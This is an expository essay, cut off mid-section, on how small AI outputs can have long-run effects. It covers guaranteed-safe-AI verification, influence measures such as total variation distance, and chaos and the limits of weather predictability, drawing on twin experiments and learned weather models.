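# Butterfly effects, cluelessness and the long-run influence of small AI outputs

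## What it means for an output to have long-run influence

The long-run influence of an AI output is the difference the output makes to the world outside the task it served, including long afterwards. An output is anything an AI system emits that the world can react to, such as a sentence, a program, or a yes or no. The subject draws on the physics of unpredictable systems, probability theory, and a debate in ethics about acts whose distant consequences nobody can foresee. It matters for AI safety because researchers hope to prove mathematically that certain outputs are safe, and such a proof covers only the quantities included in its description of the world.

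Suppose a woman asks a medical assistant whether to take her antibiotic with food, and it answers yes. Its developers have a sound proof that its answers keep the risk of a harmful reaction below some small limit. The woman makes a sandwich first, so she leaves the house twelve minutes later than she otherwise would have and catches a different bus. A driver stops for her at a crossing, and the cars behind him stop too. Computing the answer also gives off a little heat in a data centre, which stirs the air. That evening she passes the advice on to her brother, who takes a different drug. The developers' description includes her stomach, her kidneys and the antibiotic, but not the bus, the driver or her brother. Quantities that the output can affect but the description leaves out are called omitted variables.

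### What a safety proof covers

The plan to prove such things is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out its general form, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the probabilities of what comes next, or a set of candidate probability distributions if the modellers cannot settle on one. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable by giving each combination of AI policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds that score and, in the strongest case, produces a proof that others can check. The AI can remain a black box. One example in the paper is a medical adviser whose world model describes the human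 body and the environmental factors that affect disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds relative to the world model. Their definition requires the model to include all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, but not to be a complete model of the world. For a limit on drug reactions, leaving out the bus seems harmless. Leaving out the brother is harder to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the general difficulty when they discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model.

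Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, makes an adequate world model impossible even in principle. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for n steps inside the model, then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. With ε at one in a thousand, it is about 90% after a hundred steps and 37% after a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. That limits how long the AI acts, but its past outputs continue to have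 effects after the period ends.

World models of the required breadth are still an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research direction and calls them challenging to construct, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable learned models as a vision for the next generation of agents. The British research agency ARIA has shifted its £59m programme in this area, which Dalrymple launched, towards software. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had dropped a planned machine-learning team because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind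 a verifying "gatekeeper", and made cybersecurity the initial focus. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects and has abandoned a planned call for applications in physical systems.

Proofs about software have advanced quickly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with human experts, had taken four weeks to prove key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Such work has historically taken expert teams years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The proof models only processor instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains. Even so, Libnanews' *Signal* reports that some 6.5 million lines of proof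 rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the researchers assumed certain cryptographic functions were secure and left out group chats. The proof also doesn't cover what a person does after reading a message. A proof about encryption doesn't need to, but most of a medical assistant's influence depends on what the reader does next.

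### Changing what happens and changing the odds

To measure an output's influence, we need a baseline to compare it with. For the antibiotic question, the baseline could be silence, a world in which the assistant was off, or the reply of a typical pharmacist. The choice changes the result. The answer makes the woman twelve minutes later than silence would have, but earlier than if she had waited a long time on the telephone for a pharmacist to tell her the same thing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wanted an AI that would leave the world largely as it was, and their baseline was a world in which the AI never came on. They note that even this baseline is complicated, since people whose machine fails to start will probably just try again.

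Write X for the future that follows the output and Y for the future under the baseline. Both are uncertain. Let f be any measurement that assigns a future a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, or 1 if it rains in Leeds on a given day and 0 if it does not. With E for the average over everything uncertain, there are two quantities that might deserve the name of influence:

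- Realised influence: E|f(X) − f(Y)|
- Expected influence: |E f(X) − E f(Y)|

Realised influence is how much the two futures differ on average, regardless of the direction of the difference. Expected influence is the size of the average when direction is counted, so changes in opposite directions cancel.

A coin toss shows how much realised and expected influence can differ. Someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and f is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The output delays her by a second, which slightly changes how she flips the coin, so the result is in effect independent of the one that would have happened. The two results differ in two of their four equally likely combinations, so realised influence is 1/2. But the average of f is 1/2 with or without the output, so expected influence is 0.

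Armstrong and Levinstein give a version with higher stakes. On the day of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They hold that the breakfast should not count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. In effect, they treat expected influence as the thing to worry about, at least when the AI did not plan the result.

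Realised influence is always at least as large as expected influence, because the size of an average cannot exceed the average size. A small upper bound on realised influence would therefore show that both are small. But realised influence is much harder to determine, because it depends on how the two futures are paired, that is, on which X goes with which Y. Suppose both tosses are fair and only the link between them varies. If the output doesn't affect the toss, the results always agree and realised influence is 0. If the output leads to a fresh toss, realised influence is 1/2. If the output somehow always turned the coin over, realised influence would be 1. A statistician with endless records of tosses made with and without the output would find half heads in each group in all three cases, and so could not tell the cases apart. Expected influence is 0 in all three, because its formula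 uses the average of f(X) and the average of f(Y) separately.

Nobody observes the same coin toss both with and without the output, so we need a theory to pair the two outcomes. The usual theory is that the two futures are physically identical until the output and then follow the same laws. If some events are irreducibly random, there may be no fact about how they would have gone otherwise.

This matters for how one writes a specification. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an event as causing harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a man has staked his savings on heads, and count any loss as worse than the default. With probability 1/4, the fresh toss lands tails where the original would have landed heads. On this definition, the output has then harmed him, even though his chance of losing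 was 1/2 either way. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the coin example, the quantity being limited is 1/4 if it is the probability that the output causes harm, but 0 if it is the increase in the probability of harm. A strict limit on the probability of causing harm might leave an assistant with very little it could safely say.

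### One number that caps every expected influence

A useful cap on an output's influence has to hold for every measurement at once, because checking measurements one at a time can miss an effect. Suppose an output makes two independent fair coins always land the same way. Each coin still shows heads half the time, so measuring either one alone shows no expected influence, but the probability that they match has gone from 1/2 to 1.

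Total variation distance provides one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With P for the distribution of X and Q for the distribution of Y,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

This quantity is 1/2 for the two matching coins and 0 for the fresh toss of a single fair coin. If the output also raised that coin's chance of heads to 51%, the quantity would be 0.01, while realised influence would still be exactly 1/2.

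The reason it caps expected influence takes only a few lines. The average of a measurement between 0 and 1 equals the probability that the measurement exceeds a level t, added up over all levels from 0 to 1:

E f(X) − E f(Y) = ∫₀¹ [P(f > t) − Q(f > t)] dt.

For each t, "f exceeds t" is an event, so the bracket is at most TV(P, Q) in absolute value. The interval has length 1, so the integral has the same bound, and |E f(X) − E f(Y)| ≤ TV(P, Q) for every such f. No smaller bound holds for every f, because the two sides are equal when f is 1 if the event with the largest gap in probability occurs and 0 otherwise.

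The cap on the expected difference grows with the range of the quantity measured. For a quantity that runs from 0 to 8 billion lives, a distance of one in a million still allows an expected difference of 8,000. The distance is also useless when measured over complete futures, because the event "a log of this answer exists" has probability 1 after the output and 0 under silence. That alone puts the distance at its maximum of 1, whether or not the output affects the weather or the traffic. Anyone stating a bound therefore has to specify which variables it covers and how finely they are described.

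Armstrong and Levinstein deal with the log-file problem by sorting worlds into cells according to the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. One of their candidate measures of impact, meant as a penalty in the AI's objective, is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. This is weaker than total variation distance, which also covers combinations of cells. Suppose there are N equally likely cells, and an output confines the future to half of them, each again equally likely. Every cell's probability changes by only 1/N, but the total variation distance is 1/2. Another of their measures, the largest change in expected utility over a large set of utility functions, comes much closer to total variation distance. The two would be equal if the set contained every function of the chosen variables with values between 0 and 1.

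### Three questions about the same output

People who argue about long-run influence often conflate three questions: whether an output changes anything, whether it changes the probabilities of later outcomes, and whether anyone can know in which direction it changes them.

Whether an output changes anything is a question about its realised influence. Armstrong and Levinstein hold that every action and every inaction changes something, but add that it matters little if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been. Showing that an output hardly changes anything requires a stated pairing of X and Y and an upper bound on either E|f(X) − f(Y)| or the probability that X and Y differ at all in the chosen variables.

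We can answer the question about the odds with a bound on total variation distance, without a pairing. But odds depend on what one already knows. Suppose the world is deterministic and an observer knows the position of every molecule. She can predict the coin's result with and without the output, so the expected influence she calculates is 1 if the output changes the result and 0 if it does not. Averaged over all the cases she might face, it is 1/2, which equals the realised influence. So a claim that an output does not change the odds is always relative to some limited description of the present, and anyone stating a bound should specify that description.

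Total variation distance measures the size of a shift in the odds but not its direction. Suppose an output is certain to shift a fair coin's probability of heads to either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody has any idea which. The distance is 0.1 in both cases. To know the direction, we need an interval for the signed difference, E f(X) − E f(Y), that lies wholly on one side of zero. A world model that returns a set of distributions can supply an interval for this difference, but here it runs from −0.1 to +0.1, so someone who hopes for heads can't use it to determine whether the output helps. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about distant effects cluelessness, and they disagree about whether one may average the two possibilities to zero and act on that average.

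## How small differences grow

Computing one answer warms the air around a data centre very slightly, and a woman who walks to her bus twelve minutes late stirs the air a little differently. In many systems such differences die out, as when friction brings a pendulum to rest however hard someone pushed it, but in a chaotic system they grow. Chaos is deterministic motion that stays within a limited region while nearby starting states separate exponentially fast on average. The atmosphere is the example that scientists have studied most, and how soon an output changes the weather depends on how fast small differences grow in it.

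### Exponential growth

Start two copies of a chaotic system a small distance δ₀ apart. As long as the distance between them stays small, it grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt).

The rate λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, and the distance doubles every (ln 2)/λ. Solving for the time at which the difference reaches a given size Δ gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

In a 1972 talk, the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days (recounted in Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). That makes λ about 0.23 per day. At that rate, a difference of one part in ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 100 days, to reach full size. A difference a thousand times smaller takes only ten more doublings, or another 30 days. Growth stops once the two copies are no more alike than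 two randomly chosen states of the system.

Estimates of the doubling time vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites five days, from an early global model of 1966. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives about one day for errors as large as those in today's forecasts. With a one-day doubling time, the 100 days become 33.

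The title of Lorenz's talk asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, though he did not think that flaps made tornadoes any more frequent. People usually connect the butterfly with a model he had published in 1963, which describes a layer of fluid heated from below with three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With the usual values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the Lorenz system never settles down or repeats, and small differences grow exponentially. A forecaster could still predict it as far ahead as she liked by measuring the starting state precisely enough. If differences doubled every three days, each extra decimal place of precision would extend the forecast by ten days. Forecasting 200 days ahead would require an initial error of one part in 10²⁰, which is possible in principle but not achievable in practice.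 The same sensitivity lets someone who knows the state precisely steer a chaotic system with tiny pushes.

### A limit that better measurement cannot move

In 1969 Lorenz made a stronger claim, that some deterministic fluids with motion on many scales become unpredictable after a finite time, and that reducing the initial error cannot lengthen that time. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect. The 1963 model cannot show it, because its three equations do not describe how large and small motions affect each other.

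The argument depends on small things changing faster than large ones. Errors in a low-pressure system may take three days to double, but errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies below the clouds sooner still. Palmer illustrates the consequence with a forecasting model that has perfect observations and can predict low-pressure systems seven days ahead. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform, so all its errors start at scales smaller than a box. Now halve the size of the boxes. The errors start at a smaller scale and have to grow to the old box size before the original seven days begin. If errors at the smaller scale double twice as fast, this stage lasts only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again gains half as much, and so on:

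7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the horizon. In the 1963 model, any horizon is possible if the initial error is small enough, but in the 1969 argument the horizon cannot exceed 14 days unless the error is exactly zero.

The factor of one half is for illustration. If each halving of the boxes gains r times as much as the previous one, the horizon is 7/(1 − r) days, provided that r is less than 1. In Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by about 0.63, which gives a horizon of 19 days. But the theory doesn't hold at every scale. Where the energy of the motion falls off more steeply towards small scales, eddies of every size take the same time to turn over, so r is 1 and the horizon is infinite. According to Selz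 and Craig, observations of the atmosphere show this steep fall-off at large scales and a shallower one, close to Kolmogorov's, below about 400 km. So if there is a finite limit, it comes from the smaller scales.

No one has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water, imply such a limit on prediction. Palmer connects the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether smooth solutions of the equations always exist. While a flow stays smooth, its later states depend continuously on its starting state, so a forecast could reach any given time ahead if the initial error were small enough.

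In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the problem as solved, though with some controversy. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that an AI model had formalised the proof in the verification system Lean, but that nobody had independently verified it and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that ordinary weather becomes unpredictable after two weeks, because it concerns a specially arranged vortex that tightens and spins ever faster.

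The missing proof may make little practical difference. Viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the real sum has a last term. Below that scale, differences grow at a fixed rate, as in the 1963 model, but with doubling times on the order of seconds. Making a disturbance ten billion times smaller still adds 33 doublings, but at this scale they take minutes instead of 100 days. If this is right, the size of an output's first disturbance hardly affects when the output changes the weather.

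### How long the weather takes to change

Forecasters can measure the errors in their forecasts, but nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so all the figures for the growth of a tiny disturbance come from simulations. In a twin experiment, researchers run a weather model from two almost identical states and watch the runs separate.

Selz and Craig describe three stages. Differences first grow very quickly in storms and wherever else moist air rises and releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds are in completely different places. The differences then spread outwards through waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops. Finally, they grow within large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even planetary patterns no longer match.

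To find the limit, Selz and Craig used ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They ran forecasts with ten levels of initial uncertainty, from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and recorded when the spread among the forecasts reached a quarter of its maximum. Down to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, each tenfold reduction would extend the forecast horizon by the same amount, as in simple chaos. Below that, smaller differences grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

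The estimated limit on forecasts depends on the threshold and the model. Vonich and Hakim list a simulated limit of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if initial errors fell to a tenth of their present size. Finer simulations gave 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics, and averages over many forecasts have kept some skill for about 23 days. Present forecasts have not yet reached these limits. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison.

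Vonich and Hakim think the limit could be much further away. They used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to produce forecasts for 2020. For each forecast, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error relative to the weather that actually occurred. This cut the error after ten days by an average of 86% across 732 starting times. They tuned a smaller set of 61 over 32 days with greater numerical precision. In that set, forecasts of the pressure pattern at the height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33.

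No one could have made these forecasts at the time, since the adjustments used knowledge of the outcome. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept that some of the improvement is specific to GraphCast, but still regard the results as proof that starting states exist from which the weather is predictable for a month. Their explanation is that errors at small scales may affect large scales only weakly. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view and consider conventional models more reliable on the question.

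I would not take the tuned forecasts as evidence that small differences fade.

When Vonich and Hakim added a little noise to GraphCast's starting state, the differences between runs doubled about once a day until the runs had nothing in common. If Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance may take a month or more, rather than two weeks, to rearrange the large-scale weather.

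### Whether a butterfly's flap survives

Pielke, Shen and Zeng object that a real butterfly could not cause a tornado. Viscosity turns the motion of very small eddies into heat, so the swirl behind a wing would die out almost at once, before it could grow. Shen and colleagues have also criticised Lorenz's 1969 model. As Vonich and Hakim report, it leaves out dissipation and the process by which large storms draw energy from temperature contrasts, and Lorenz later acknowledged the criticism.

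The usual reply is that some difference remains after viscosity removes the swirl. The flap's energy becomes heat, which leaves the air very slightly warmer and its molecules moving differently. If the atmosphere magnifies any part of that difference, the difference will shrink at first and then grow. The noise in Vonich and Hakim's twin runs did this, decaying initially and growing exponentially by the third day. GraphCast represents nothing as small as a butterfly, so the runs show only that a difference can decay at first without disappearing.

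Colliding molecules magnify differences extraordinarily fast. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry calculated how many collisions it takes for the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe to change the paths of gas molecules completely. The answer was only about fifty. Rough figures for air at sea level, with the molecules treated as hard balls, give much the same result:

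- An electron ten billion light years away pulls on two neighbouring molecules almost equally, and only the inequality matters. Between one collision and the next, about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, it shifts one molecule relative to the other by some 10⁻¹⁴⁵ metres.
- A molecule that strikes another slightly off its original line leaves at a slightly different angle. It then travels nearly two hundred times its own diameter before the next collision, so each collision multiplies the shift by about 300.
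- To become as large as a molecule, the shift has to grow by a factor of about 10¹³⁵. Setting 300ⁿ = 10¹³⁵ gives n ≈ 55, which takes less than a hundred-millionth of a second.

The calculation is purely classical. Quantum uncertainty in the molecules' positions is vastly larger than 10⁻¹⁴⁵ metres, so the calculation doesn't establish that remote electrons determine how the air moves. It does show that the initial size of a difference matters little when the difference grows exponentially.

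Different molecular paths are not the same as different weather, because wind and temperature are averages over enormous numbers of molecules. The reply to Pielke, Shen and Zeng works only if random molecular motion can change how the smallest eddies develop. Bandak and colleagues argued in 2024, from theoretical estimates and simplified models of turbulence, that it can, and that this motion alone would affect the largest eddies within a few of their turnover times. They did not establish this for the full Navier–Stokes equations, so whether a butterfly can change the weather remains an open question.

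Most AI outputs can affect the weather more easily, by changing what people do. When the woman catches her bus and a driver brakes for her, the vehicles push cubic metres of air around, in eddies about a thousand times larger than those that viscosity wipes out directly.

### Learned models that miss the effect

Developers may one day train a world model on data instead of building it from physics, and weather models are a good test of what such training captures. Selz and Craig first ran this test in 2023, using the physics-based model ICON and the learned model Pangu-Weather. They cut the differences between starting states to a thousandth of their usual size. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about a hundred-thousandfold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather, the differences grew only at the slow rate typical of large weather systems. Taken literally,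 the Pangu-Weather result would mean that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Their 2026 study covered six AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora again showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but the growth did not follow the rain as it did in ICON. Selz and Craig attribute this growth to numerical noise, probably from the reduced precision of calculations on graphics processors. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the rapid growth disappeared.

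Newer models generate many possible forecasts from one starting state by adding randomness internally. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with a physics-based set of forecasts from the European weather centre in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread among forecasts grew realistically. At about 400 km, the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not catch up. The other three started with about as much spread as the atmosphere allows at that scale, so their growth could not be tested. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models struggle with rapid small-scale growth, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM.

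*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training data. The study used another of Lorenz's simplified systems, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A neural network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. A network of the same design trained on every variable at every time step magnified small differences much as the true system does, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

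Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the growth was much more like ICON's, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this faster growth is the real butterfly effect, since even the one-hour version was trained on data without the smallest motions. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one of these remained skilful 6.5 days into the past. That should be practically impossible, because running viscosity and other dissipation backwards in a physical simulation makes errors explode.

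AI weather models were therefore still failing the test in September 2026. The networks in these experiments omitted the fast variables, and they forecast well because they learned those variables' average effect. If a verifier used such a model to compare the future after an output with the future after silence, the two would stay nearly identical for much longer than they would in reality. The verifier would then underestimate realised influence. Checking the model against past data would not expose the problem, because the better forecasters in these experiments were the ones that got the growth of small differences wrong.

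It is less clear whether the model would also get expected influence wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that climate models learned from coarse data can closely reproduce the main statistics of the simulations they imitate. But they also cite idealised learned models that respond wrongly to an outside push when variables are missing. Representing what is missing as randomness is a partial remedy. Palmer argues that no deterministic formula can consistently stand in for the motions a weather model is too coarse to resolve, and most weather models now include random terms for them. The kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe returns probabilities, so it could include such terms, but someone would still have to find out how large they should be.

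### From a late bus to different people

Small differences also spread through human affairs. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an example in Greaves, in *Cluelessness*.

She imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach every place at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Those people do the same to others. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will do countless things the other would not have done, such as having different children.

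Nobody could measure this whole chain, because that would require comparing a birth with one that never happened. Some of its links can be observed, however. A camera could record the woman with the antibiotic leaving home and the cars stopping behind the driver, and biologists can count the many millions of sperm that compete for an egg and check that they differ genetically. The claim that a few seconds would change which sperm fertilizes the egg is an inference from those numbers, though a very plausible one.

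By a rough estimate, the woman's lateness would probably change at least one conception by the third day. Britain has around 1,800 births a day among some 69 million people, so on any given day about one person in 20,000 conceives or fathers a child who will be born. If her lateness changes the timing of 500 people's evenings, the chance that one of them was about to become a parent that night is about 1 in 40. If each of the 500 then disturbs the next day of ten more people, the delay reaches 5,000 people on the second day and 50,000 on the third. The 500 and the ten are guesses, but smaller numbers would mostly just postpone the result.

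Timetables and habits counteract this spread. A bus can make up lost time, and the woman may be at her desk by nine either way. Many delays may well disappear within hours, though nobody has measured a city's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. A change in who is born does not fade in this way. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon approach zero. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on an act is likely to rise with each generation.

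Even if traffic absorbs every delay, the assistant's answer could still have effects through the weather. If the twin experiments are roughly right, then some weeks later it rains at different times and places than it would have if the assistant had not answered. Rain changes when people leave work, whom they meet and when they go to bed. On this reasoning, almost every child conceived more than a month or two after the answer would be a different child. That conclusion relies on simulations of how small differences grow in the atmosphere and on an untested inference about conception, and its timing could easily be wrong. But neither the traffic effects nor the weather effects make rain more likely, or a child more likely to be a girl.

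## When an effect disappears from the probabilities

Edward Lorenz began *Predictability* (1972), his talk about the butterfly in Brazil, with two cautions. If one flap of a butterfly's wings can help produce a tornado, so can every other flap by any butterfly, and so can everything people do. A flap can also equally well help prevent a tornado. He therefore proposed that over the years "minuscule disturbances neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of tornadoes and other weather events, and at most change the order in which they occur.

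If Lorenz was right, a flap can have a large realised influence on the weather in Texas while its expected influence is close to zero. The evidence in his talk concerns only whether small disturbances grow. His only argument that flaps don't change how often tornadoes occur was that a flap could prevent a tornado as well as produce one. That is not enough, because two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely. In some much simpler systems, though, we can work out exactly what happens.

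### Doubling a number ten times

The doubling map, written x → 2x mod 1, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. It is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It is chaotic because a small difference between two starting numbers doubles each time the map is applied.

Suppose x starts at 0.3 under the baseline and an output nudges it to 0.3003. Ten doublings multiply the difference by 1,024, so the two values end up about 0.31 apart.

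Suppose that nobody knows the exact start. Without the output, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 307/1024 and 308/1024, an interval slightly less than a thousandth wide that contains 0.3. The output adds 0.0003 to the starting value, which shifts the whole interval by that amount. After ten doublings, the original interval and the shifted one have each stretched to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly once, so all values are equally likely with or without the output. The positions in the table are for the exact starts, and the last column compares the two intervals.

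| Step | Without the output | With the output | Distance apart | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3003 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.6000 | 0.6096 | 0.0096 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.6000 | 0.7536 | 0.1536 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.2000 | 0.5072 | 0.3072 | 0 |

Let f be 1 if x is below one half and 0 otherwise. After ten steps, f differs between the two futures with probability 0.61, so the realised influence is 0.61. The average of f is 1/2 in both futures, so the expected influence is zero. It is also zero for every other measurement of x, because the two distributions are now identical.

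Writing the number in binary shows why. Doubling it moves its digits one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the binary point. Someone who knows the starting number to within 1/1024 knows its first ten binary digits and nothing about the rest. After ten steps those ten digits are gone and only random digits remain. The output has added a fixed amount to them, which leaves them just as random.

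The total variation distance stays at 0.31 for nine steps and then drops to zero. At step nine, the values that are possible only without the output lie exactly one half away from the values that are possible only with it, so the next doubling sends both sets to the same values. Stretching alone does not change the distance, which drops to zero only because the map sends different numbers to the same result.

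The effect reaches exactly zero only because the blur has a convenient width. With a blur of exactly 1/1000, each distribution would be within 2.3% of uniform after ten steps and within about 0.02% after twenty. For smooth starting distributions, *One-Dimensional Divergence-Type Jacobi Operators Driven by The Doubling Map* (2026) proves a general bound. Let g be the starting density and f a smooth measurement whose average over the whole range is zero. After n steps, the average of f is at most a constant divided by 2ⁿ, where the constant depends on the typical size of f and on how high and steep g is. Knowing the start more precisely makes g steeper, which delays convergence slightly. About a thousand times more precision adds ten steps.

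If the output added a smaller amount, 0.0000003, the total variation distance between the two distributions would start at 0.0003. Applying the same rule to both distributions can never increase that distance, so the expected influence on any measurement between 0 and 1 would never exceed 0.0003. After twenty steps, however, the two values would again be about 0.31 apart.

### Mixing

The general name for this behaviour is mixing. A system is mixing if, for any two events A and B,

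P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows,

where P on the right is the system's long-run distribution. Knowing that the system started in A eventually tells you nothing about whether it is in B. Put another way, the correlation between a measurement taken now and one taken later falls towards zero, which mathematicians call decay of correlations. How fast it falls depends on the system. *Statistical properties of dynamics. Introduction to the functional analytic approach* (2015) covers smooth maps that, like the doubling map, stretch a circle everywhere, and shows that their distributions converge exponentially fast. Where a map stretches unevenly, the convergence can be slower. *An optimal transportation approach to the decay of correlations* (2017) obtains only polynomial rates for some maps of that kind, so that the remaining gap shrinks like a power of 1/t.

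In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Brett Park applies mixing to the butterfly. He holds the rest of the atmosphere exactly fixed and considers all the slightly different ways the butterfly might flap, and all the ways it might sit still. He compares the two sets to two cookies full of tiny sprinkles, where each sprinkle is a precise way of flapping, or of not flapping, that leads to a tornado in Texas at a given time. Because chaos scatters the sprinkles finely and evenly, they take up the same share of both cookies. The probability of the tornado is therefore the same whether or not the butterfly flaps. Park corrects the philosopher Barry Loewer, who wrote that a flap could change the probability of a storm.

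Park also holds that if the butterfly flapped and a tornado later struck, the tornado very probably would not have struck without the flap. This is consistent with the previous claim, though it sounds contradictory. Suppose the chance of a tornado at that place and hour is one in a million. Not flapping amounts to a fresh draw with the same odds, so in the cases where a tornado struck, a fresh draw would almost certainly produce none. In the cases where none struck, it would produce one in a million. Overall, the flap prevents a tornado as often as it causes one. Its expected influence is therefore zero, while its realised influence, averaged over all possible outcomes, is about two in a million.

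Two events can also be independent simply because neither affects the other. In Park's example, a man sneezes in London moments before the tornado touches down in Texas. His sneeze leaves the tornado's probability unchanged because its effects could not reach Texas in time. As with the coin tosses, nobody could tell the sneeze from the flap by statistics alone, even though only the flap affects the tornado.

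It is uncertain how far this applies to real weather. Park assumes that the atmosphere is at least roughly chaotic in the way the simple models are, and he acknowledges that even an idealised system is hard to prove chaotic. The argument also has a technical gap, because the definition of mixing applies to starting regions that have some extent in every direction, while the possible flaps form an infinitely thin slice when the rest of the atmosphere is held fixed. In some mixing systems, a slice that points in the wrong direction shrinks instead of spreading. Park argues that a slice cannot point entirely in such a direction if tiny changes along it alter the tornado. He also simulates Lorenz's 1963 equations to show a line of starting states spreading over the whole region in which the system moves. This makes the conclusion plausible for the weather but doesn't prove it.

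### A street that clears itself

In the doubling map, all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the start. Many everyday systems look random at each step as well. Suppose that a street is either clear or jammed, and that every ten minutes it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. If p is the probability of a jam now, the probability ten minutes later is

p′ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

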